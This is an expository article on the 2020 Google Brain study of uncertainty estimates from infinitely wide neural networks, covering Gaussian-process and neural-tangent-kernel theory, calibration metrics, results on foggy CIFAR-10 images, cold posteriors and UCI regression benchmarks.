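# Uncertainty Estimates from Infinitely Wide Neural Networks: The Study by Adlam, Lee, Xiao, Pennington and Snoek

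## How an infinitely wide network becomes a Gaussian process, and how calibration is measured

A neural network that classifies images normally outputs a probability for each possible label, and users treat the largest as its confidence. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the predictions are right. For example, a well-calibrated classifier is right on about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. Many networks assign probabilities close to 1 to answers that are wrong much more often than those probabilities imply, and this overconfidence usually gets worse on inputs that differ from the training data.

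In *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors* (2020), Ben Adlam, Jaehoon Lee, Lechao Xiao, Jeffrey Pennington and Jasper Snoek of Google Brain considered two possible causes of this overconfidence. The final version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021. The first possible cause is the implicit prior, the probability distribution over functions that an architecture and its random initial weights define before any data come in. This prior might favour overconfident functions. The second is training, since gradient descent settles on one function that fits the data and leaves out all the others that would fit about as well.

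Bayesian inference can tell the two apart. It starts from the same prior but weighs every function by how well it explains the data, with no optimizer involved. Nobody can do this exactly for networks of ordinary size, and the approximations can fail badly. One common approximation treats the weights as independent of each other after training. Juengermann, Laasri and Merkle (2022), in *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks*, cite a proof that this makes the average prediction of a very wide network go to zero whatever the data are. An infinitely wide network needs no such approximation because its prior is a Gaussian process (GP), a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian.

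### Random weights and the central limit theorem

Take a network with one hidden layer of $N$ units and an input $x$ with $d$ entries. Its output is

$$z(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{N} W_j\,\phi(h_j(x)), \qquad h_j(x) = b_j + \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_{jk}x_k,$$

where $\phi$ is the activation function, for example the ReLU, $\phi(h)=\max(h,0)$. Initialization draws all weights and biases independently with mean zero. The first-layer weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/d$, the second-layer weights $\sigma_w^2/N$, and the biases $\sigma_b^2$.

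Each hidden unit contributes one term to the sum. The terms are independent, because no two units share weights, and they all have the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, their sum approaches a Gaussian as $N$ grows, and dividing the weight variance by $N$ keeps the sum finite. The same argument shows that the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian, as the definition of a GP requires. The randomness comes from drawing the weights, so the GP describes the distribution of networks that the initialization could produce, each of which is a fixed function.

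Radford Neal showed this for one hidden layer in 1994. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended it to deep networks by induction. Once the units of one layer behave as independent GPs, each unit of the next layer is a sum of many independent terms, so the central limit theorem applies again. The result is called the neural network Gaussian process, or NNGP.

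Its mean is zero everywhere, so its kernel, the function that gives the covariance between the outputs at two inputs, determines everything else. The kernel follows layer by layer:

$$K^0(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\frac{x\cdot x'}{d}, \qquad K^{l}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u)\phi(v)\big],$$

where $u$ and $v$ are Gaussian with the variances and covariance from the layer before. For ReLU the expectation has a closed form,

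$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u)\phi(v)\big] = \frac{s_u s_v}{2\pi}\,\big(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big),$$

where $s_u$ and $s_v$ are the standard deviations of $u$ and $v$, and $\theta$ is the angle whose cosine is their correlation.

Suppose, for example, that the network has one hidden layer, $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and no biases, and receives two orthogonal inputs whose squared norm equals their dimension $d$. The first layer gives each input a variance of 2 and the pair a covariance of 0, so $\theta = \pi/2$. The output covariance is then $\frac{2}{2\pi}\cdot 2\cdot 1 = 2/\pi \approx 0.637$. For an input paired with itself, $\theta = 0$ and the output variance is again 2. The outputs therefore have a correlation of 0.32 even though the inputs are orthogonal, because ReLU units never output negative values.

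### Conditioning on data

Suppose that each training target equals $f(x)$ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$. Write $X$ for the training inputs and $y$ for their targets. The posterior at a new input $x_*$ is Gaussian, with mean and variance

$$\mu(x_*) = K(x_*,X)\,\big[K(X,X)+\sigma_\epsilon^2 I\big]^{-1} y,$$

$$\sigma^2(x_*) = K(x_*,x_*) - K(x_*,X)\,\big[K(X,X)+\sigma_\epsilon^2 I\big]^{-1}K(X,x_*).$$

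The mean is a weighted sum of the training targets. The variance starts at its prior value and shrinks more when the new input correlates more strongly with the training inputs. In the example, where the two inputs are orthogonal, a noiseless observation of the value 1 at the first input gives the second input a mean of $0.637/2 = 0.318$ and a variance of $2 - 0.637^2/2 = 1.80$, about a tenth below its prior value. The variance does not depend on the targets $y$, so it would still be 1.80 if the observed value were 100.

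Changing only the depth of the network changes how much uncertainty remains after an observation. With a second hidden layer, the covariance in the example rises from 0.637 to 0.987 while both variances stay at 2, and the same observation now leaves a mean of 0.494 and a variance of 1.51. Lee and colleagues showed that in ReLU networks all pairs of inputs approach full correlation as layers are added, until the kernel barely distinguishes between them. The architecture's implicit prior is therefore an assumption about the data that could be a poor one.

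The formulas also separate two kinds of uncertainty. The posterior variance $\sigma^2(x_*)$ is epistemic, meaning that more data would reduce it. The noise $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is aleatoric. It comes from ambiguity in the labels and stays however much data one collects. Adlam and colleagues argued that the datasets on which deep learning succeeds have little label noise, so that most of the uncertainty is epistemic and averaging over many possible functions matters most.

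By then, some evidence suggested that the GP described real networks reasonably well. Lee and colleagues treated class labels as numerical targets and trained on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. The ReLU GP classified 55.7% of test images correctly, against 53.1% for the best fully connected ReLU network. Both figures are low for CIFAR-10 because a fully connected network does not use the layout of an image. Trained networks came closer to the GP's accuracy as they got wider, and test images with a larger posterior variance had larger errors on average.

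### What gradient descent does instead

Ordinary training does not sample from this posterior, even at infinite width. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, worked out what happens when infinitely many such networks start from different random weights and gradient descent trains each of them to the end on squared error. The central quantity is the neural tangent kernel (NTK),

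$$\Theta(x,x') = \nabla_{\!\text{weights}} f(x)\cdot\nabla_{\!\text{weights}} f(x'),$$

which measures how far a gradient step on the error at $x'$ moves the output at $x$. In a network of ordinary width this kernel is random and drifts during training. In the infinite limit it is the same for every draw of the weights and stays fixed. For ReLU it starts from $\Theta^0 = K^0$ and follows

$$\Theta^{l}(x,x') = K^{l}(x,x') + \sigma_w^2\,\Theta^{l-1}(x,x')\,\frac{\pi-\theta}{2\pi}.$$

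Training then takes a network from its initial function $f_0$ to

$$f_\infty(x_*) = f_0(x_*) + \Theta(x_*,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(y - f_0(X)\big).$$

Each network keeps its initial function and adds a correction in proportion to its initial errors on the training set. Since $f_0$ is a draw from the NNGP, the trained ensemble is Gaussian as well. Writing $A = \Theta(x_*,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}$, its mean and variance are

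$$\mu_{\text{ens}}(x_*) = A\,y, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{ens}}(x_*) = K(x_*,x_*) - 2A\,K(X,x_*) + A\,K(X,X)\,A^{\top}.$$

If training stops at time $t$ with learning rate $\eta$, the matrix $\Theta^{-1}$ in $A$ becomes $\Theta^{-1}(I - e^{-\eta\Theta t})$.

In these formulas, $K$ describes the networks at initialization and $\Theta$ describes how training changes them, whereas a GP posterior uses a single kernel for both. In the two-input example, $\Theta$ is 4 for an input paired with itself and 0.637 for the two different inputs, so gradient descent subtracts $0.637/4 = 0.159$ times the initial error at the first input from the output at the second. At the second input, the ensemble's mean is 0.159, half the Bayesian value, and its variance is 1.85. Bayesian conditioning instead uses the factor 0.318, which cancels as much of the initial randomness at the second input as possible.

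He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that in general the ensemble's spread is never smaller than that of the NNGP posterior. They also identified why the ensemble is not a posterior under the NTK. The initial functions would need the NTK as their covariance (a variance of 4 in the example), but they have only the part that comes from the last layer, which is 2. Adding a fixed random function to each network supplies the missing variance. The modified ensemble does sample from a posterior, and its variance in the example is 3.90. He and colleagues acknowledged that whether the larger variance helps depends on the data, because no prior is ever exactly right. A simpler way to get a posterior is to train only the last layer by gradient descent, since the two kernels then coincide and the ensemble samples from the NNGP posterior.

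Researchers are still working out how closely a trained network of finite width follows these formulas. Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, proved that for one hidden layer of $n$ units, the squared Wasserstein distance (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the trained network and the Gaussian process shrinks at least as fast as $\log n / n$. The proof needs a bounded activation function, which rules out ReLU, though their experiments suggest the result holds for ReLU too. Because its kernel is fixed, the infinite network also learns no new features from the data, which is probably its biggest difference from the networks people use.

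### Three scores for a confident classifier

The study relies on three measures, and lower is better for all of them. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ predictions into groups $B_s$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_s \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_s) - \text{conf}(B_s)\big|.$$

The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, $\sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. Researchers normally average both over all test images.

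In a two-class problem with equally common classes, an overconfident classifier might assign 95% probability to its chosen label every time but be right 70% of the time. A second classifier might make the same choices with 70% confidence, and a third might assign 50% to each class for every image.

| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% confident | 70% | 0.25 | 0.545 | 0.935 |
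| 70% confident | 70% | 0 | 0.420 | 0.611 |
| Always 50/50 | 50% | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |

The overconfident classifier does worse than the coin flip on Brier score and NLL, although it is right far more often. The last row also shows the weakness of ECE, which is perfect for a classifier that has learned nothing. Brier score and NLL are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities, so they reward both accuracy and calibration. NLL penalizes rare, confident mistakes much more heavily than Brier score does. Assigning the correct label a probability of 0.0001 gives an NLL of 9.2, while a Brier score can never exceed 2.

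### What the 2019 benchmark had found

The standard comparison at the time came from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), including Snoek. They trained classifiers on clean data and tested them under dataset shift, a change in the inputs between training and use. For images, they used the corruptions introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), such as blur, noise and fog. They applied 16 types of corruption at five strengths to the CIFAR-10 test set, which gave 80 corrupted versions with the correct labels unchanged.

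Papers differ in how much of this collection they use, so their averages are not always comparable. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) counts 19 types for CIFAR, while *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses 15, all at the highest strength.

Two of the methods matter most here. Temperature scaling divides a trained network's raw outputs by one number, fitted on held-out data, before turning them into probabilities. In the example above, dividing by about 3.5 would bring the 95% down to the correct 70%. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks with different random initializations, a method that Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, had proposed as a simple alternative to Bayesian networks. The benchmark's ensembles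 had ten members. It also included dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time and averages many passes. These are the results over the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets:

| Method | Median ECE | Upper-quartile ECE | Median Brier | Upper-quartile Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.425 | 0.747 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.392 | 0.670 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.349 | 0.633 |
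| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.299 | 0.572 |

(The benchmark's written formula for the Brier score divides by the number of classes, which would cap a ten-class score at 0.2. The published numbers are evidently undivided, like those of Adlam and colleagues.)

Ensembles had clearly better Brier scores. Their ECE was better under heavy corruption, but at the median, dropout was slightly better. Size alone did not explain the ensembles' advantage, since single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong shift. Ensembles of five gave most of the benefit of larger ones.

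Temperature scaling has a more mixed record than its reputation in 2020 suggests. It worked well on clean images and still helped on corrupted ones, but its ECE rose steeply as the corruption got stronger, because a correction fitted to clean data need not suit corrupted data. On a dataset of advertising clicks, it gave a slightly worse Brier score than using no correction.

Researchers disagreed about why ensembles did so well. Andrew Gordon Wilson argued that they are a form of Bayesian averaging, while Stanislav Fort and colleagues credited the variety of solutions that separately initialized networks find. The success of ensembles gave Adlam and colleagues a reason to study the infinite-width limit, and they ran their regression method on the same corrupted images. They noted that they had not compared it against stronger baselines that came out while they were preparing the paper.

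## Bayesian classification compared with ordinary training

To test whether the implicit prior favours overconfident functions, Adlam and colleagues built a classifier that uses the prior without any gradient descent. Their model, NNGP-C, draws a separate score function $f_k$ from the NNGP for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A softmax turns an image's ten scores into probabilities:

$$p(y=k\mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

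Ordinary classifiers end with the same softmax, so an untrained network of infinite width is a draw from this model's prior. Write $F$ for the scores of all training images and $y$ for their labels. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the labels:

$$p(F\mid y) \;\propto\; \mathcal{N}(F;0,K)\,\prod_i \text{softmax}(F_i)_{y_i}.$$

The softmax factors are not Gaussian, so this posterior has no closed form. NNGP-C instead draws samples from it, computes the class probabilities of a new image under each sample and averages them.

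### One step of elliptical slice sampling

The samples come from an algorithm that Murray, Adams and MacKay (2010) introduced in *Elliptical slice sampling*. Each step starts from the current scores $F$ and their likelihood $L(F)$, which here is the product of the softmax factors.

1. Draw a second set of scores $\nu$ from the prior.
2. Draw a number $u$ between 0 and 1 and set the threshold $u\,L(F)$.
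3. Draw an angle $\theta$ from the full circle and propose $F' = F\cos\theta + \nu\sin\theta$.
4. If $L(F')$ is above the threshold, $F'$ is the next sample. If not, cut the range of angles at the one that failed, keep the part that contains zero, and draw again.

All proposals lie on an ellipse through $F$ and $\nu$. Rotating along it leaves the joint prior probability of the two sets unchanged, so the algorithm only needs to check the likelihood. An angle of zero gives back $F$, which always passes, so the search shrinks towards an acceptable point without a step size to tune.

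Suppose there is one training image and two classes, and the current scores are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other. The likelihood is 0.73, so with $u = 0.8$ the threshold is 0.58. If $\nu$ is $(-1.2,\ 0.6)$, an angle of 2 radians gives the scores $(-1.51,\ 0.55)$ and a likelihood of 0.11, which is below the threshold, so the proposal is rejected. A second angle of 0.3 radians gives $(0.60,\ 0.18)$ and a likelihood of 0.60, so that proposal is accepted.

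With 45,000 training images and ten classes, $F$ has 450,000 entries. The classes share one kernel, so the sampler needs only a single 45,000 by 45,000 matrix, which takes up 16 gigabytes in double precision. Factorizing it takes about $3\times10^{13}$ arithmetic operations and is done once. Each later draw of $\nu$ requires about $2\times10^{10}$. Because one threshold applies to all 45,000 labels together, large rotations will usually fail it. Each step therefore tends to change the scores only a little, and many draws are necessary. Adlam and colleagues acknowledged that convergence could be slow. They did not report how many samples they drew or how they checked convergence, which matters because the exactness of NNGP-C depends on its sampler.

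### Matching the networks

The amount of computation required limited the study to fully connected networks and convolutional networks without pooling. Pooling averages each feature over all positions in the image before the output layer, and it makes the kernel take far more computation. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, typically needed around 1,200 GPU hours to compute one pooling kernel for all of CIFAR-10.

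Adlam and colleagues found that NNGP-C was sensitive to the kernel's settings. They ran 250 trials with Vizier, Google's automated tuning service, and kept the settings with the best log-likelihood on 5,000 validation images. They tuned the activation function, the depth (up to five layers, or two for convolutional kernels), the spread of the weights and biases, a small constant added to the kernel's diagonal, and the kernel scale, a factor between 0.01 and 100 that multiplies the whole kernel.

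The finite networks used the kernel's values for every setting the two had in common. Vizier tuned only their learning rate, number of training steps and width (up to 512). In a supplementary comparison, it tuned all their settings from scratch.

### Results on clean and foggy images

The paper gives NLL as a total over the 10,000 test images. The table below gives the average per image and adds a classifier that assigns 10% to every class.

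| Test images | Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | NLL per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Fully connected network | 0.487 | 0.209 | 0.711 | 1.74 |
| Clean | Fully connected NNGP-C | 0.518 | 0.072 | 0.629 | 1.40 |
| Clean | Convolutional network | 0.576 | 0.283 | 0.685 | 2.18 |
| Clean | Convolutional network, fully tuned | 0.632 | 0.265 | 0.605 | 2.12 |
| Clean | Convolutional NNGP-C | 0.609 | 0.031 | 0.519 | 1.12 |
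| Strongest fog | Fully connected network | 0.241 | 0.279 | 0.961 | 2.63 |
| Strongest fog | Fully connected NNGP-C | 0.251 | 0.057 | 0.847 | 2.07 |
| Strongest fog | Convolutional network | 0.287 | 0.420 | 1.052 | 3.39 |
| Strongest fog | Convolutional network, fully tuned | 0.301 | 0.472 | 1.104 | 4.11 |
| Strongest fog | Convolutional NNGP-C | 0.289 | 0.134 | 0.846 | 2.20 |
| Any | Uniform guess | 0.100 | 0 | 0.900 | 2.30 |

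(These are the figures in the October 2020 preprint. The published ICLR version differs only in two fully connected accuracies, which are 0.001 lower.)

The convolutional network classifies 58% of clean images correctly, but its NLL is barely better than that of a uniform guess. The NLL would be about this high if the network gave the true label a probability of around 1% on the images it got wrong. In the strongest fog, its accuracy is 29%, and its NLL and Brier score are both much worse than those of a uniform guess. Its ECE of 0.420 there implies an average confidence of about 71% if the network was overconfident throughout.

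The convolutional NNGP-C is almost exactly as accurate in that fog, but far less confident. It still beats a uniform guess, though only slightly on NLL (2.20 against 2.30). Its ECE is more than four times as high as on clean images, so a large enough change in the images can still harm its calibration. Fog was the only corruption for which the study reported NNGP-C results, so they give little evidence about blur or noise. NNGP-C was also less confident than the networks on images from outside CIFAR-10's ten classes.

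The fully tuned convolutional network was more accurate than NNGP-C on clean images and at all five strengths of fog. Adlam and colleagues wrote that NNGP-C beat its finite counterpart on every metric, but this is true only when the network uses settings chosen for the kernel. The fully tuned network was still badly calibrated, so using the kernel's settings can't explain most of the calibration gap.

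The fully tuned fully connected network was slightly worse on clean images than the one with borrowed settings (47.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.217). The search could have picked those same settings, so it evidently didn't find the best ones.

### How much of the gap comes from training?

Adlam and colleagues concluded that the poor calibration came partly from training rather than from the prior. The results support the conclusion about the prior fairly well, because if these architectures made every model that used them overconfident, NNGP-C would have been overconfident on clean images too.

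The part about training is harder to establish because the comparison changes several things at once. NNGP-C has infinite width, uses Bayesian inference instead of gradient descent, and averages over many functions, whereas the trained network predicts with one. Averaging alone usually lowers confidence, because functions that disagree about an image give less extreme probabilities when averaged. The NNGP-C experiments did not include the obvious control, an ensemble of trained networks, although ensembles had already done well in the benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues.

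*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, which shares several authors with the study, suggests how much such a control could matter. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues compared finite networks with kernels on CIFAR-10, using squared error. For fully connected networks, ensembling closed the accuracy gap to the kernels. Convolutional networks without pooling gained 10 to 15 percentage points from combining early stopping with a penalty on large weights, which put them ahead of the kernels. The researchers measured accuracy and not calibration, so the size of the effect on ECE is unknown. Still, the networks Adlam and colleagues trained were probably a weak example of what ordinary training can do, since the researchers list no weight penalty among the settings they tuned and their shortest allowed run for a convolutional network was 131,072 steps.

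The Bayesian classifier also got more help with calibration than the finite network. The kernel scale controls how large the scores are under the prior. A small scale keeps the softmax probabilities close to uniform, and a large one pushes them towards 0 and 1. Choosing the scale by validation likelihood therefore adjusts confidence using held-out data, much as temperature scaling does. The finite network had the same scale at initialization, but training can then enlarge its scores if that lowers the loss. It was not temperature-scaled afterwards. Temperature scaling would probably have removed much of its calibration error on clean images, but less of it in heavy fog.

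NNGP-C shows that a wide-network prior can give well-calibrated predictions after someone has tuned it for that purpose. This doesn't establish whether the default priors from standard initialization are equally good, and two of the same authors had already found a problem with one of them.

### Cold posteriors

In early 2020, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues reported in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that Bayesian networks of ordinary size predicted better when they departed from Bayes' rule. The ordinary posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, written $e^{-U}$. A tempered posterior is proportional to $e^{-U/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. Setting $T = 0.1$ counts every training example ten times and raises the prior to the tenth power. For a 20-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, temperatures below 0.1 clearly improved accuracy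 and NLL, and the benefit lasted down to 0.0001. At $T = 1$, the Bayesian network did worse than one trained in the ordinary way.

This "cold posterior effect" is awkward for Bayesians, because no other temperature should beat $T = 1$ on average if the prior and likelihood are right and the inference is accurate. Wenzel and colleagues did find that $T = 1$ was best in small networks with synthetic data drawn from the prior.

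Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, found the same effect in infinitely wide networks. They used the softmax model of NNGP-C and the same sampler, with 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and a kernel with two hidden layers at a standard initialization. Temperatures below 1 improved both likelihood and accuracy in these networks, so finite width can't be the only cause of the effect.

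Adlam, Snoek and Smith blamed the amount of label noise that the prior assumes. CIFAR-10's labels are reliable, so two people who independently label the same photograph should almost always agree. Under a softmax prior, however, each label is a random draw from the class probabilities. With two classes and independent scores of variance 1, two labels for the same image differ 36% of the time. They calculated that even a variance of 1,000 leaves a 2% chance of disagreement, and that a temperature of 0.01 reduces this to about 0.4%. Assuming too much label noise makes the model give too little weight to its training labels, and cooling the posterior corrects for that.

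Adlam and colleagues isolated the mechanism in a regression experiment. They generated 100 data points from a known GP, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and fitted them under three assumptions about the noise. When they assumed the correct value, $T = 1$ gave the best likelihood. When they assumed a standard deviation of 1, the best temperature was below 1, and when they assumed 0.01, it was above 1. In GP regression, tempering leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the variance by $T$, which is the same as rescaling both the kernel and the noise, so tuning the temperature is a way to tune the prior. This exact equivalence does not hold for classification.

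A prior that assumes too much label noise makes a classifier too cautious, whereas the trained networks were overconfident. The fog results hint at such caution in the fully connected NNGP-C. Its ECE fell from 0.072 on clean images to 0.026 at the second-strongest fog, as one would expect if it started out underconfident and its accuracy then fell towards its confidence. The companion paper therefore strengthens the case that the prior does not cause overconfidence, but weakens the case for treating the Bayesian posterior as the ideal against which to judge training. Neither paper tried cooling after Vizier had tuned the kernel scale, so it is unclear how much cooling would still help then. It could also worsen calibration in heavy fog, where the convolutional NNGP-C was probably already too confident.

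Label noise is one of several explanations for the cold posterior effect. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) reviews experiments in which the effect disappeared once researchers turned off data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image. Others saw it persist under a more principled form of augmentation, and one group suspected that it arises because benchmark datasets leave out ambiguous images. The review concludes that the effect has multiple causes, which all seem to involve underfitting or overestimating label noise. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that it occurs only when the ordinary posterior underfits. Approximate inference can also produce it. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026), cooling an approximate posterior by the right amount recovered the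 predictions of the exact one.

### An infinite ensemble trained on cross-entropy

The cleanest way to separate the effects of training and averaging would be to compare NNGP-C with an infinite ensemble of trained, infinitely wide networks. In 2020, the formulas for such an ensemble covered only squared error, while classifiers normally train on cross-entropy, the average NLL on the training set. A network that fits its training labels can always lower this loss by enlarging its scores, so the scores grow without limit. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) proved in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* that at any finite width the network's tangent kernel then drifts away from the fixed NTK as training continues.

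Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, found two ways to prevent this. One adds a penalty of $\frac{\beta}{2}$ times the squared distance between the weights and their initial values. The other is label smoothing, which gives every wrong class a small positive target probability so that the best scores are finite. In both cases they treated the softmax as part of the loss and applied the theory to its input scores. They proved that the kernel stays nearly constant and that the gap between the network and its linear approximation shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width.

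With the penalty, the scores $z$ of a fully trained network on its training images satisfy

$$\beta\,\big(z - f_0(X)\big) = \Theta(X,X)\,\big(q - \text{softmax}(z)\big),$$

where $f_0$ is the initial function and $q$ holds the target probabilities. The scores at a new image follow directly:

$$f_\infty(x_*) = f_0(x_*) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\Theta(x_*,X)\,\big(q - \text{softmax}(z)\big).$$

To sample a member of the ensemble, one draws $f_0$ from the NNGP at the training and test images, solves the first equation numerically and substitutes the result into the second. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the softmax probabilities over many draws. The draws are independent, so no Markov chain has to converge, but each draw requires solving for 450,000 unknowns on a problem the size of CIFAR-10.

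The penalty helps set the network's confidence. In the earlier example with two orthogonal inputs, the NTK is 4 for each input with itself and 0.637 between them. A single score now separates two classes, and the initial function is zero at both inputs. After training on one label at the first input with the penalty at $\beta = 1$, the network gives that label a probability of 74% there and 54% at the second input. With $\beta = 0.01$, the probabilities are 99% and 67%. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the score at the first input grows without limit. Anyone comparing the ensemble with NNGP-C would therefore have to tune the penalty as carefully as the kernel scale.

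As with squared error, the ensemble is not a Bayesian posterior. Plenk and colleagues showed that each member is the most probable function under a GP prior centred on that member's initial function, so the members differ only because of their initializations. They also compared a Gaussian approximation of the ensemble with a standard Gaussian approximation of the posterior under the NTK, and the posterior always had at least as much variance.

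Their experiments were small, covering a one-dimensional problem with three classes and a network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. On the digits, the kernel diverged under ordinary cross-entropy, changed noticeably before settling with label smoothing, and hardly changed with $\beta = 0.01$. They did not measure calibration or use CIFAR-10, so they did not make the comparison missing from the 2020 study, though it is now possible. That comparison would show how much of NNGP-C's advantage remains when both methods have infinite width and average over many functions. It could not fully settle whether ordinary training causes overconfidence, because the penalty and label smoothing both stop the scores from growing without limit, which is probably a large part of why ordinary networks are overconfident.

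## Exact regression, alone and on top of a pre-trained network

NNGP-C needs a slow sampler because its softmax makes the posterior non-Gaussian. Adlam and colleagues avoided the sampler in a second model, NNGP-R, by treating the targets as numbers with Gaussian noise, so that standard formulas give the exact posterior. NNGP-R was fast enough to run on the whole corruption benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues instead of on fog alone.

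### Turning regression into class probabilities

To classify CIFAR-10 images, NNGP-R fits ten numerical targets per image, 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other nine. For a new image, each class $k$ has its own posterior mean $\mu_k$, and the predicted class is the one with the highest mean. The posterior variance $\sigma^2$ depends on the images and not on the targets, so all ten classes share it, and one matrix factorization is enough for all of them.

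The means are not probabilities. They can be negative, and nothing makes them add up to 1. Adlam and colleagues therefore compared three rules for computing a confidence. Their main rule, which they called "exact", is the probability that class $i$ comes out highest when one draws a value for every class from the posterior:

$$p_i = \Pr\big[z_i = \max_k z_k\big], \qquad z_k \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_k,\sigma^2).$$

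They estimated it by sampling. The pairwise rule multiplies the probabilities that class $i$ beats each rival separately, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$p_i \;\propto\; \prod_{j\neq i}\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The softmax rule uses only the means and a temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\mu_i/\sqrt{T}}}{\sum_j e^{\mu_j/\sqrt{T}}}.$$

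Suppose two classes have means of 0.8 and 0.2. The exact rule gives the first class a probability of 92% if the posterior standard deviation is 0.3, and 76% if it is 0.6. The pairwise rule gives the same answers with two classes, while the softmax rule with $T=1$ gives 65% in both cases. With more classes, the exact and pairwise rules differ. If one class leads two tied rivals by 1.41 standard deviations, the exact rule gives it 75% and the pairwise rule 82%.

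Only the softmax rule needed temperature scaling, because the targets are so small. Even if the means reproduce a label perfectly, with one 1 and nine 0s, the softmax gives the correct class a probability of only $e/(e+9)$, or 23%, so the classifier would look badly underconfident however accurate it was. The other two rules divide the gaps between the means by $\sigma$, which already puts them on a sensible scale. After temperature scaling, the softmax rule was competitive with the others even though it ignores the variance. This suggests that, on these images, the overall scale of the confidences matters more for calibration than differences in variance between images.

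The regression posterior is exact, but Adlam and colleagues acknowledged that the confidences do not come from a valid probability model of the labels, because a Gaussian allows values that no label can take. Similar training images shrink the variance equally whether their labels agree or conflict, so ambiguity in the labels affects only the means. Adlam and colleagues suggested that the rule works anyway because the posterior averages over many functions and CIFAR-10 has little label noise.

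### Eight regression datasets

Regression needs no such rule because the target is already a number. Adlam and colleagues tested exact regression on eight small datasets from the UCI repository, a standard benchmark for Bayesian networks, with 308 to 11,934 examples each. They tuned a fully connected kernel on validation data and averaged the results over 20 train/test splits. They compared this kernel with dropout, deep ensembles, an approximate Bayesian network called PBP-MV, and a GP with the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $\beta e^{-\gamma\|x-x'\|^2}$. The RBF kernel depends only on the distance between two inputs and predates the work on infinite networks.

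The table below gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE) and the NLL, which can be negative here because it comes from a probability density.

| Dataset | NNGP-R RMSE | Best other RMSE | NNGP-R NLL | Best other NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 3.07 | 2.90 (dropout) | 2.65 | 2.40 (dropout) |
| Concrete strength | 5.25 | 4.82 (dropout) | 3.19 | 2.93 (dropout) |
| Energy efficiency | 0.57 | 0.45 (PBP-MV) | 1.01 | 0.78 (RBF) |
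| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 0.07 | 0.07 (PBP-MV, RBF) | −1.15 | −1.28 (PBP-MV) |
| Naval propulsion | 0.00 | 0.00 (all) | −10.01 | −10.07 (RBF) |
| Power plant | 3.61 | 3.82 (RBF) | 2.77 | 2.78 (PBP-MV) |
| Red wine quality | 0.57 | 0.62 (dropout) | −0.98 | −0.78 (RBF) |
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 0.41 | 0.60 (RBF) | 1.07 | 0.49 (RBF) |

NNGP-R had the lowest error on five datasets, but two of those were ties, and on naval propulsion every method's error rounds to zero. NLL is the better test of the uncertainty estimates, and NNGP-R had the best NLL on only two datasets, one of them by less than the standard error. The RBF process had the best NLL on three. NNGP-R and the RBF process each beat the other on NLL on four datasets, so these results give little reason to prefer a neural prior for its uncertainty estimates.

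The wine result is also odd. A Gaussian forecast with a constant spread and an RMSE of 0.57 cannot average an NLL below about 0.86. A score of −0.98 means that the model's predictions for some wines had very little spread and almost no error, which could happen if the dataset contains repeated rows.

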